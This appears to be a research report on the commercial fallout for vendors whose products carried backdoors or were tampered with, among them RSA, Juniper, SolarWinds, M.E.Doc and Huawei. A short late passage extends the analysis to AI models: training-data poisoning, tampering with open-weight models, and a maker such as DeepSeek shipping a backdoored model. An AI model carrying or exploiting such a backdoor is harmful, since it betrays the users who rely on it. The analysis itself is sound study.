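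Evidence that the NSA had deliberately weakened the Dual EC random number generator emerged on 5 September 2013, when the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times wrote that the agency had engineered the "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007, and had privately called pushing the standard abroad "a challenge in finesse". NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and removed it from a draft revision of the standard in 2014. The final removal came in 2015, according to Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors*, which adds that the backdoor still can't be proven without the secret numbers. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told a conference in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to use something so slow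 and ugly. His account is hard to reconcile with reports that the agency paid RSA to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

### RSA's ten million dollars

In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE, citing two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees he interviewed thought the company had made a mistake. Several said the government had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security.

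Two days later, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having entered into a secret contract to build in a generator it knew to be flawed. It said that it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in strengthening encryption, that customers could always pick another generator, and that after concerns arose in 2007 it relied on NIST to settle the question. RSA denied secrecy, knowledge of the flaw and intent, but it did not deny in the statement that the NSA had paid it. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the statement a non-denial because it did not address the core of the story, and a security consultant told CRN much the same (*RSA Denies Report That NSA Paid It $10 Million*).

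On the evidence so far, RSA may have been more deceived than complicit in 2004. Its conduct after August 2007 is harder to excuse. By then, a security company could have read a short public explanation of the attack, and RSA's customers were using the Dual EC generator unless they had switched it off. According to a post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only after NIST had recalled it.

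The technology writer John Gruber (2013) wrote that if the story about RSA was true, the company might as well shut its doors, "because no one will ever trust them again." Mikko Hypponen, a Finnish security researcher, cancelled his talk at RSA's annual conference in San Francisco, but he did not expect the company or the conference to suffer, or other speakers to cancel, according to an extract from his open letter in eWeek's *RSA Show Boycott Spreads in Wake of NSA Allegations*. Other speakers did cancel, though. EFF counted nine withdrawals, and many of the nine moved to a rival event called TrustyCon.

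He seems to have been right about the rest, since attendance at the RSA Conference grew after the scandal. *RSA 2013* (Balaouras, Ferrara and colleagues, 2013) put it at 24,000 in the year before the scandal. In February 2014, two months after the Reuters story, the organisers announced a record of more than 28,500 (RSA Conference, 2014). They reported 33,000 in 2015 (RSA Conference, 2015) and more than 43,000 in 2017 (RSA Conference, 2017).

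The conference is a poor measure of trust in RSA, though. About 400 companies exhibited there in 2014, and most visitors presumably came to see them and each other. An attendee writing for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, thought the boycott was misguided because any blame belonged with the company's products rather than the conference. He saw about 30 seconds of protest all week. The industry was also booming, so attendance might have grown even faster without the scandal.

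Revenue is a better guide. ITWeb reported that RSA's revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2013, which began after the Snowden reports but was almost over when Reuters revealed the contract. In 2014, the first full year after that, RSA's revenue grew by 5%, according to EMC's *Form 8-K* (2015). Total revenue at EMC, the data-storage company that then owned RSA, also grew by about 5%, from $23.2 billion to $24.4 billion. RSA's slowdown might reflect some lost trust, but one strong quarter is a weak baseline, and a business that is losing its customers does not usually grow as fast as its parent company.

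These figures still can't show what happened to BSAFE itself, because RSA made most of its money from other products, such as the SecurID tokens that employees use to log in, and BSAFE's revenue was too small to noticeably affect the total. In 2015 RSA announced that it would wind the toolkit down, though a later owner reversed the decision. The announcement might have been a delayed effect of the scandal, but paid encryption toolkits had been losing customers to free alternatives for years. RSA's handling of a 2011 attack on SecurID had also already tarnished its reputation, as CRN noted, so some of the most easily alarmed customers may have left by 2013.

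RSA's eventual sale price is even weaker evidence. EMC bought RSA for about $2.1 billion in 2006, and Dell, which had acquired EMC, sold RSA to a group of investors for almost the same sum in 2020. After inflation, that is a loss of about a fifth. But in those fourteen years EMC had added several acquired companies to RSA and the login market had changed, and Dell kept BSAFE when it sold the rest. The price does rule out Gruber's prediction, because a security company that nobody trusted would not have sold for $2 billion.

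### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper's NetScreen devices are firewalls that also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt the data that offices and travelling staff exchange. On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. The code would let a knowledgeable attacker take control of a device and decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper explained little more, so outside researchers compared the patched software with older versions. Within five days, the cryptographer Matthew Green, who watched and helped, described the result as "beyond belief" in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015).

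In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the history of the compromise from dozens of software releases. In 2012 an intruder replaced Dual EC's point Q by changing its x-coordinate, updated the expected answer of a self-test, and apparently changed nothing else. Anyone who knew the secret value d for the new point could then read VPN traffic. A separate change, present by April 2013, added a hidden password that gave full control of the device.

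The intruder needed so little because Juniper had already done most of the work. Version 6.2 of ScreenOS, released in October 2008, introduced Dual EC and altered the surrounding code at the same time:

| Part of the software | Before 2008 | From version 6.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of fresh randomness | The device's own physical randomness | Dual EC, with a Q of Juniper's own | Brought in the weakness |
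| How often the software drew on it | Once every 10,000 requests | On every request | Dual EC ran every time |
| Loop counter and output memory | Separate for each routine | Shared between two routines | Raw Dual EC output reached the network |
| Length of nonces | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Gave an attacker enough output; about 26 bytes are necessary |
| Making of nonces | When needed | In advance, usually before the keys | One recorded connection was often enough to break it |

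As a safeguard, Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second, trusted generator, which would have hidden the mathematical structure that the attack needs. The loop that ran the second generator was supposed to continue while its counter was 31 or less. But the routine that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that this safeguard and its own choice of Q protected them. In fact, the safeguard had not worked since 2008, and by the time of the assurance Juniper's devices were shipping with the intruder's Q.

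An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS based on the second generator without noticing that it was never used. Several experienced researchers also missed the bug, even though they knew the routine probably had one, until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted the counter. Testing a device from outside would not have helped, because output made with the intruder's Q looks just as random as output made with Juniper's. To confirm their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from the recorded traffic alone.

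It is still unclear whether the 2008 changes were innocent. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them. Sharing a variable by accident is a common programming mistake, and preparing nonces in advance makes connections start faster. But the researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit in nonces longer than 20 bytes, and the first four changes were all necessary for the attack. Juniper never said how it had generated its own Q or why it had chosen Dual EC, even after a congressional hearing. Its first repair only restored the old Q. It promised to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

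The best public evidence about the intruders comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2021, which Heninger quotes. Citing two people involved in Juniper's inquiry and an internal document, Bloomberg blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It dated the hidden password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found the password in a release from April 2013, so the account is probably not right in every detail. Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon had made some contracts conditional on Juniper including Dual EC. If so, Juniper was mildly complicit in 2008, when it accepted a doubtful algorithm to please a customer, before becoming the intruders' victim in 2012.

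Juniper's total revenue rose slightly after the disclosure, from about $4.9 billion in 2015 to $5.0 billion in 2016, but its sales of security products fell by roughly a quarter, from about $436 million to $318 million. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a visible penalty, and it was in the part of the business that the compromise affected. But security sales had already slipped in 2015, rivals such as Palo Alto Networks were growing fast, and Juniper was replacing its ageing NetScreen line with newer firewalls that ran different software. Lost trust could well explain some of the fall, though nobody seems to have separated its effect from these other factors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper for about $14 billion and completed the purchase in July 2025. It mainly wanted Juniper's networking business, so the price shows only that the company as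 a whole had survived.

### Lotus Notes in Sweden

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, weakened its program Notes for the NSA and disclosed this publicly. Large organisations used Notes for e-mail and shared documents. In the mid-1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and Heninger writes that companies understood the limit for easy export to be a 40-bit key. Foreign customers complained that 40 bits were too few, and in January 1996 Lotus presented a compromise at RSA's conference.

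The export edition of Notes encrypted messages with a 64-bit key, but it also encrypted 24 of those bits with an NSA public key and attached them to the message. The NSA could decrypt those 24 bits and search for the remaining 40, about a trillion possibilities. Anyone else had to search all 64 bits, which takes nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work.

Swedish officials appear to have missed the announcement. In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that members of parliament, some 15,000 tax authority employees and several hundred thousand other Swedes were using the export edition of Lotus Notes. Lotus immediately confirmed how the system worked. The story caused alarm in Sweden and became a standard example in European debates about American surveillance. But no well-documented wave of cancellations followed, and the number of Notes users worldwide kept growing for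 the rest of the decade.

Lotus was in a better position than RSA because it had told the truth and could blame a law that bound every American exporter. A Swedish agency that switched to another American product would have got a plain 40-bit key, which was no stronger against the NSA and far weaker against everybody else. Still, the case fits poorly with the idea that customers punish a vendor once they know. These customers had proof from the vendor that a foreign intelligence agency held part of every key, but they were evidently more worried about replacing the system a whole tax authority used for its correspondence. The arrangement lost its purpose when the United States loosened its export rules in 2000.

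### The bill for NIST and the NSA

NIST had more to lose than RSA in one respect, because it sells nothing and depends entirely on other people choosing to follow its advice. Embarrassing correspondence came out after 2013. In one draft, Kelsey had asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check a passage that was beyond his expertise, and Bernstein and colleagues remark on how blindly NIST trusted the NSA. In 2014, a panel of outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA.

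Yet NIST's customers did not leave either. In February 2014 the RSA Conference gave its public-policy award to Patrick Gallagher, the head of NIST. In 2016 NIST invited designs for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers from around the world sent in 82, and companies in many countries have since adopted the winners. NIST recovered by running the competition in public, with years of open attacks on the candidates, so that people could trust the process without having to trust the institution.

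The damage to the NSA was more direct. In 2013 it published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and submitted them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO had accepted Dual EC in 2005, after the United States objected to its entire existing draft and supplied a 153-page replacement. This time, Heninger writes, critics found the ciphers' margin of safety too small, and mistrust of the agency led an ISO working group to reject them. Nobody showed that either cipher contained a backdoor, but the agency's past conduct led experts to demand more proof from it than from an ordinary designer.

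The NSA also lost control of its own design. Dual EC kept out anyone who did not know d, but it could not stop an intruder from replacing Q. Juniper's customers included the US federal government, so if Bloomberg's account is right, hackers working for China used an American backdoor to read traffic that the NSA was supposed to help protect.

No public document shows how much traffic the agency ever read by exploiting Dual EC, so it is impossible to say how it would weigh these losses against its gains. It lost some influence, but other ISO working groups later adopted Simon and Speck.

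## What happened to vendors whose products were altered without their consent?

Juniper's intruders exploited a weakness the company itself had shipped. In four other cases, state agents acted without the vendor's knowledge. The NSA opened parcels from Cisco Systems, the American maker of network equipment. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, also targeted the secret keys in SIM cards from Gemalto, a Dutch company. Russian intelligence altered updates to Orion, network-monitoring software from the Texas firm SolarWinds, and to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program.

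| Vendor | Time hidden | Who disclosed it | Sales afterwards | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | About 4 years or more (by June 2010 to May 2014) | Journalists with Edward Snowden's documents | $47.1 billion in the year to July 2014, $49.2 billion in each of the next two | About $24 at disclosure, $29 a year later |
| Gemalto | 4 to 5 years (2010–11 to February 2015) | Journalists with Snowden's documents | €2.5 billion in 2014, €3.1 billion in 2015 and 2016, helped by a large acquisition | Down several percent the next day |
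| SolarWinds | About 9 months (March to December 2020) | FireEye, a security company that used Orion | About $719 million in 2021 and 2022, $759 million in 2023 | Down about 35% within the month |
| M.E.Doc's maker | About 10 weeks (April to June 2017) | Security companies and Ukrainian police | No public accounts | Not listed |

### Cisco's missing orders

Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) describes a June 2010 NSA newsletter in which a department head explained how staff diverted shipments of routers and servers bound for a surveillance target, installed "beacon implants", resealed the boxes and sent them on. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a fuller version of the document, in which one implant called back to the NSA only after several months. Other customers' routers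 had not been altered, so Cisco had nothing to recall. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document identified no specific products and no new vulnerabilities. The company began sending some equipment to false addresses so that the NSA would not know which customer it was for.

Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) reports that orders fell from a year earlier by 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil, and 18% each in China, India and Mexico. These figures, the best known of those often cited as evidence that the affair hurt Cisco, date from November 2013, six months before the photographs of the opened boxes came out. They could at most reflect anger about NSA spying in general, which Snowden had begun to expose that June.

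Cisco's orders fell exactly as much in China as in India, which had less reason to distrust American equipment. This suggests that distrust was not the main cause. Mexico is a poorer comparison, since Mexicans had just learned that the NSA had hacked their president's e-mail, and Brazilians had had similar news. Emerging economies were also in trouble that summer. Their currencies had dropped after the US Federal Reserve hinted in May at tighter monetary policy, and Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future than thriving in* (2013) notes that IBM's revenue from emerging markets fell by 9%. In the United States, too, phone and internet companies cut their orders from Cisco by 10%. Cisco blamed its weak sales to such customers on delays while they tested new routers and on its own retreat from unprofitable set-top boxes.

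Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, told investors that the NSA affair was having an impact in China but that its effect across emerging markets was "fairly nominal". His head of sales added that it was making customers stop and rethink. The finance chief told Reuters that he could not easily separate politics from the economy, according to BIIA's *Cisco Results Buffeted by Macroeconomic Conditions*. The shares fell 12%. Cyran (2013) wrote in *Not so secret* that Chambers' excuses had worn thin, and pointed to growing competition. Revenue in the following quarter was 7.8% lower than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*.

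So Russia's and Brazil's orders probably fell mostly for economic reasons, while China's fell partly for political ones. Even the Chinese losses were not purely reputational. Fortune mentions talk that Beijing was retaliating for American limits on Huawei, and Reuters reported in February 2015 that the number of Cisco products on a central government purchasing list fell from 60 in 2012 to zero by late 2014. A government that wants to promote its own suppliers may drop foreign products whether or not it fears a backdoor.

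In May 2014 Chambers sounded much more worried in a letter to President Barack Obama, which Scuiletti (2014) reported for PBS. Chambers wrote that such conduct was undermining confidence in American technology. He had reason to understate the problem to investors and overstate it to the president. Cisco's sales rose by about 4% in the financial year after the disclosure.

### The forecasts for American cloud companies

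Analysts expected far worse for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power and hold their customers' data. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that they would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years, assuming that foreign rivals would take 10 to 20% of their foreign business. In a survey he drew on, 10% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% were less likely to use one. James Staten of Forrester, a research firm, thought the damage could reach $180 billion by 2016 if customers avoided other kinds of hosting too.

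Amazon's cloud revenue then rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Castro could still be right, because he predicted a loss relative to what American companies would otherwise have earned, and Amazon might have grown even faster. His think tank wrote in 2015 that the loss would probably be far more than $35 billion. Market share is a better test, since his forecast depended on customers moving to foreign suppliers. Synergy Research, which tracks the industry, estimates that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from over a quarter in 2017 to about 15% in 2022. These figures start too late to capture cancellations in 2013, but they show no lasting move away from American suppliers. The survey respondents may have been sincere and then found that no European company offered the same service at a similar price.

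### Gemalto's keys

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy. The phone and the network use this key to work out the temporary keys that encrypt calls. Gemalto put the keys on the cards and sent copies to its customers, including some 450 phone companies. According to Mok (2015), The Intercept reported on 19 February 2015 that the NSA and GCHQ had hacked Gemalto and stolen keys. The cards worked as designed, but a spy with a copy of a card's key could decrypt recorded calls without touching the phone.

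Six days later, Gemalto (2015) said that the operation "probably happened". It had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 but could not identify the culprits. It denied that they could have led to a massive theft, saying the intruders had reached only its office network. It also said it had never supplied four of the twelve phone companies on the spies' list, including the Somali one from which they reportedly took 300,000 keys. Several security researchers doubted that six days was long enough to rule out a deeper intrusion by two of the world's best-equipped agencies.

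No large phone company seems to have publicly dropped Gemalto over the affair. Gemalto issued several profit warnings in 2016 and 2017, and the French group Thales bought it in 2019 for €51 a share, well below its price before the leak. By then demand for SIM cards was shrinking and American banks had overstocked on chip cards, and these two problems are enough to explain most of the decline.

### SolarWinds

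SolarWinds is the most informative of the four because it published figures on how many customer contracts it kept. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the system that builds the company's Orion software from source code and replaced one file with its own version during the build. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as a routine update. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who chose which victims to pursue. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* reports that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, but that by February 2021 the White House had counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies as compromised.

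FireEye found the tampering while investigating a breach of its own network, which it had noticed when someone registered a second phone to an employee's account. Without that mistake by the attackers, the backdoor might have gone undetected for much longer.

Customers with older licences pay SolarWinds every year for maintenance. The renewal rate for this business was above 90% in 2020, and the company expected it to fall to the low or mid 80s in 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports a smaller drop, from 92% to 88% over the year after the attack. SolarWinds' *Form 10-K* for 2024 reports a rate of 96% for 2023 and 97% for 2024.

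These percentages slightly overstate retention, because the company divides what customers pay to renew by what they paid before, so price rises push the rate up. The rate also leaves out anyone who switches to a subscription. Still, the loss was small. Maintenance brought in about $120 million a quarter in 2021, so four percentage points were worth roughly $19 million a year, or a little under 3% of revenue.

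New customers are a harder test of a vendor's reputation, since they have no installed system to replace. SolarWinds's sales of new licences fell by a third in the first quarter of 2021, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. But the company told investors that licence sales had been falling for two years, and blamed the pandemic and its own push towards subscriptions as well as the attack. Revenue in 2022 was $719 million, short of the $730 million to $750 million it had forecast that February, though a strong dollar reduced the value of its foreign sales. SolarWinds probably lost a year or two of modest growth because of the attack.

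SolarWinds's legal and clean-up costs from 2022 to 2024 came to about $84 million, of which insurers paid $50 million. The costs included a $26 million settlement with shareholders, which insurance covered in full. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, with fraud. The SEC (2023) alleged that they had misled investors about known weaknesses, citing an engineer's 2018 warning that the remote-access system was "not very secure". A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. A year later, the two sides told the court that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). The SEC dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion", according to its *SolarWinds Corp.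 and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

Shareholders fared worse than one would expect from the customer figures. SolarWinds (2025) announced that the investment firm Turn/River Capital had bought the company in April 2025 for $4.4 billion, or $18.50 a share. That price is not comparable with the share price of around $23.50 just before the disclosure, because in 2021 SolarWinds merged every two shares into one and spun off a business called N-able. An investor with two old shares, worth about $47, ended up with an N-able share worth $13 on its first day, $18.50 from the buyout and $2.50 in special dividends, or $34 in total. This was a loss of more than a quarter, while the American stock market rose by about 40%. Much of the fall came within days of the disclosure, so fear of the consequences clearly caused that part, but slow growth and higher interest rates may explain why the shares never recovered.

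The United States responded in April 2021 by sanctioning Russia and expelling ten of its diplomats. Neither measure stopped Russian hacking, and Russia had no stake in SolarWinds' sales.

### M.E.Doc

The family that owned Intellect Service, the maker of M.E.Doc, looked much less innocent. About 80% of Ukrainian companies used the program, and it was installed on some 1 million computers. In the spring of 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into its update servers and added a backdoor to at least three updates. ESET, a Slovak security company whose analysis UNIAN republished, found that the backdoor collected each organisation's official registration number, so the attackers knew whose computers they had reached. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on every machine it could reach. It spread to companies around the world, and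 the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

The attackers exposed their own backdoor by using it so destructively. *The MeDoc Connection*, by Cisco's Talos security researchers, traced every installation to M.E.Doc's updates within days. The owners at first insisted they had checked the update "100 times", according to Firstpost's *Family firm denies any involvement in NotPetya cyber attack*. Armed police raided their offices the following week, and the chief executive, Olesya Bilousova, then admitted that the backdoor existed. According to eSecurity Planet's *NotPetya Cyber Attacks Point to a Need for Comprehensive Risk Management*, a Ukrainian official said the servers had not been updated since 2013. The head of the cyber police said antivirus firms had warned the company many times and those responsible would face criminal charges for neglect, according to Tripwire (2017).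 No conviction seems to have followed.

That July, Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc software installed at some 1 million computers* reported that Ukraine's tax service had stopped using M.E.Doc. Other customers had less choice. According to TechCentral, M.E.Doc was one of only two programs the tax service authorised for filing returns electronically, and Ukrainian business publications had been recommending it as a replacement for 1C, a Russian accounting program. Ukrainian businesses still widely used M.E.Doc years later. Without sales figures it is impossible to say how many customers left, but the company survived even evidence of serious negligence.

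### A story nobody proved

The case of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, shows how investors and customers can react when nobody knows whether a product is compromised. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's circuit boards at subcontractors' factories in China, and that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it in unusual detail. The American and British government cybersecurity agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious chips, and nobody has publicly produced one. Bloomberg has never withdrawn the story, and it published a longer version in 2021.

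Supermicro's shares lost about 41% of their value in a day, more than SolarWinds lost in a month over a real attack. But the shares were already vulnerable, since Nasdaq had suspended trading in them that August over late accounts. They were back above their old price by the end of 2019. Sales grew from $3.4 billion in the year to June 2018 to $3.5 billion the following year, most of which fell after the story. But some customers did ask for boards made outside China, and Supermicro moved production accordingly. A sudden fall in the share price therefore seems a poor guide to how many customers will leave.

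### Did customers forgive the victims?

SolarWinds still calls itself "the victim" in its annual report, and customers may have renewed at a high rate because they agreed. If so, its case is weak evidence of how they would treat a guilty vendor.

Sympathy probably helped, but it can't explain the whole pattern. RSA kept growing after a credible accusation of complicity, while Juniper's security sales fell although it too was a victim of intruders. M.E.Doc kept a large part of its market even after the police publicly blamed its owners. Customers would have found both SolarWinds and M.E.Doc hard to replace, because large organisations relied on SolarWinds' Orion to run their networks and companies relied on M.E.Doc to pay their taxes. CRN found only one customer that had publicly abandoned SolarWinds by the spring of 2021, the e-mail security firm Mimecast, which the intruders had attacked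 through Orion. Renewals were slightly lower among federal agencies than among companies, although SolarWinds' largest federal customer bought more. One would expect lower renewals among agencies if the likeliest targets cared more about their own safety than about who was to blame.

A model maker could plead that it was a victim, for instance of outsiders who poisoned its training data, but whether people believed it would depend on the evidence. The NSA's own newsletter supported Cisco's claim. M.E.Doc gave Cisco's researchers its logs and source code, and investigators of the SolarWinds attack could show how the intruders had swapped the file. If somebody tampers with an open-weight model after release, the maker can prove it fairly easily by publishing a digital fingerprint of the original file, which will not match the altered one. If the tampering happened before release, there would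 be no mismatch, and the maker would have to open its training data and internal records to investigators whom foreign customers trust. A Chinese company might not be free to do that, especially if the suspect was its own government. It is hard to imagine the head of a Chinese AI company sending Xi Jinping a letter of complaint and releasing it to the press, as Chambers could with Obama.

DeepSeek might lose customers even if it convinced them that it had been deceived, because they would still have a backdoored model and might be able to replace it in an afternoon.

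## What happened to vendors accused of serving a rival state?

Huawei, Nvidia and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky also say they are innocent, and nobody has publicly proved that any of them put a backdoor in its products. Governments shut them out of markets anyway. In some of those markets, their sales fell much further than those of RSA, Juniper or SolarWinds did after real compromises.

### Who looked for a backdoor in Huawei

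In October 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee concluded that the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence" and urged American phone companies to buy elsewhere. The public version of its report described no backdoor. The committee complained mostly that the two firms had dodged questions about their ownership and their ties to the Communist Party, and it kept further evidence in a classified annex. Later that month Reuters reported that an 18-month White House review had found no clear evidence of Huawei spying for China, though the reviewers worried about flaws that hackers could exploit.

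The NSA searched more aggressively, according to Snowden documents that the New York Times and Der Spiegel described in March 2014. It broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters, read executives' e-mail and copied source code. It wanted to find links to the Chinese army and learn how to spy on other countries through the Huawei equipment those countries had bought. Nothing in the published documents shows that the NSA found a backdoor made for Beijing. An intelligence agency might well keep such a find secret, but by 2019 Washington was struggling to persuade its allies to ban Huawei and had a strong reason to show them proof. In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through the interfaces police use for wiretaps. The officials were describing a capability and published no technical evidence, and Huawei denied the claim.

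From November 2010, Britain inspected Huawei's products with the company's cooperation. Security-cleared analysts at HCSEC, a Huawei-owned centre in Banbury, took the equipment apart and reported to the British authorities. A board with a government chairman and a Huawei deputy checked their work. In 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), about 40 staff completed 42 product evaluations and found "serious and systematic defects". These included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in parts of the software that anyone on the network could reach. Some broadband products had such serious holes that British phone companies had to take "extraordinary action", and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that oversaw the work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had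 caused the defects.

That finding does less to clear Huawei than it seems to. An intruder can exploit an unprotected stretch of memory equally well whether a careless programmer or an intelligence officer left it there, and a deliberate flaw is easy to hide in a product with hundreds of accidental ones. For years the analysts also couldn't be sure that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed a match for only eight product builds. After nine years of unusually good access, they had a long list of bugs but no way to tell whether anyone had planted any of them.

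The centre sent its findings to the phone companies as well as to Huawei. All four British mobile operators had Huawei 5G base stations in 2019. They were still buying from Huawei, although they had read more bad news about its security than almost any other customers in the world.

### What the bans cost Huawei

The most damaging measure against Huawei came in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying a firm without a licence. The department did not cite a backdoor. It cited activities against American security and foreign policy interests, including alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones. A year later the US government extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and from September 2020 Huawei's main chipmaker, TSMC in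 Taiwan, could not supply it.

Huawei's revenue rose from 721 billion yuan in 2018 to 891 billion in 2020, then fell to 637 billion in 2021. It has grown every year since, reaching 881 billion yuan ($127.5 billion) in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 468 billion yuan, 9.6% more than a year earlier, Baptista reported for Reuters, but profit fell by 36% because of more expensive components and higher research spending.

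| Revenue in billions of yuan | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | Change, 2018 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 372 | 598 | 413 | 616 | +66% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 205 | 181 | 131 | 161 | −21% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 82 | 64 | 54 | 50 | −39% |
| Americas | 48 | 40 | 29 | 37 | −22% |
| Total, with other income | 721 | 891 | 637 | 881 | +22% |

The 2018 figures come from Pandaily's *Huawei Tops $100 Billion Revenue, 19.5 Percent Rise in Sales* and Converge Digest, the 2020 and 2021 figures from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*, and the 2025 figures from TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*.

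The collapse in Huawei's revenue in 2021 seems to have had more to do with a lack of chips than with distrust. About 94% of the lost revenue came from the consumer business, which was mainly phones. Huawei could not get enough chips, and in November 2020 it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips without it. Nearly three quarters of the lost revenue was in China, where no one had banned Huawei and many buyers regarded it as a national champion. Revenue from network operators, the customers with most to fear from a backdoor, fell by only 7%.

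Huawei's business outside China has shrunk by about a quarter since 2018, and some of that decline was in phones. An analyst told Fortune (2020) that the loss of Google had made the phones "a tough sell" abroad, except in places such as Russia and Southeast Asia where people relied on Google less. KrASIA attributes the 13.9% fall in Asia-Pacific sales in 2019 partly to the loss of Google and partly to pauses in phone companies' investment. In the Americas, revenue grew by 9.6% that year, even though Huawei had stopped doing business in the United States.

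The effects of the bans are easier to separate from those of the accusations in individual countries than in these regions. Australia had already kept Huawei out of its national broadband network in 2012, so suspicion of the company was not new there when the government banned it from 5G in August 2018. Huawei still had its best year in Australia in 2018, with revenue up 18% to A$735 million and equipment sales to phone companies up 20%, according to *Huawei Australia has record year despite 5G woes* (Bushell-Embling, 2019). The next year, its business with phone companies fell by 21% and its profit by 78%, and a director blamed the ban, according to *Huawei Australia sees 5G ban start to bite* (2020).

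Britain's ban followed in July 2020. Six months earlier, the government had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the network. It changed its mind because the American chip rules would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and the National Cyber Security Centre no longer thought it could manage the risk. British phone companies had to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment and have until the end of 2027 to remove what they have. City AM's *Huawei issues UK sales warning as restrictions hit hard* gives the British subsidiary's turnover as £1.26 billion in 2019 and £188 million in 2024, a fall of 85%. BusinessCloud reports that the subsidiary's staff shrank from nearly 900 to 176. TechRadar's *Huawei UK revenues fall as 5G ban makes impact* notes that the American sanctions also made Huawei's phones less attractive to British buyers.

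Ireland is a rough comparison for Britain, since customers in both countries had heard the same accusations but only the British had to act on them. Ireland passed a law allowing the government to restrict risky suppliers, but Huawei was still working on Irish 5G in 2024. The Irish Times' *Huawei in Ireland sees turnover drop* (2024) puts its Irish sales at €98.8 million in 2023, or about €19 per inhabitant. The British subsidiary's turnover fell from about €21 per inhabitant in 2019, before the ban, to €4 in 2023. The two companies may record sales somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

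German phone companies were free to choose their suppliers for even longer. Strand Consult, a Danish research firm, estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59% of the equipment in Germany's 5G radio networks, slightly more than its 57% share of the older 4G networks. In the United States, dozens of small rural phone companies kept their Chinese equipment after the House committee's warning and began removing it only when Congress required them to and promised to pay. The approved cost reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

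Some customers left without a government order. In Canada, Bell and Telus chose Nokia and Ericsson for their 5G networks in June 2020, almost two years before the government banned Huawei. They may have distrusted Huawei, but they could also see a ban coming and had reason to doubt that a company cut off from advanced chips could deliver. Because a threatened ban can have much of the effect of a real one, such departures are poor evidence of what customers would do without government pressure.

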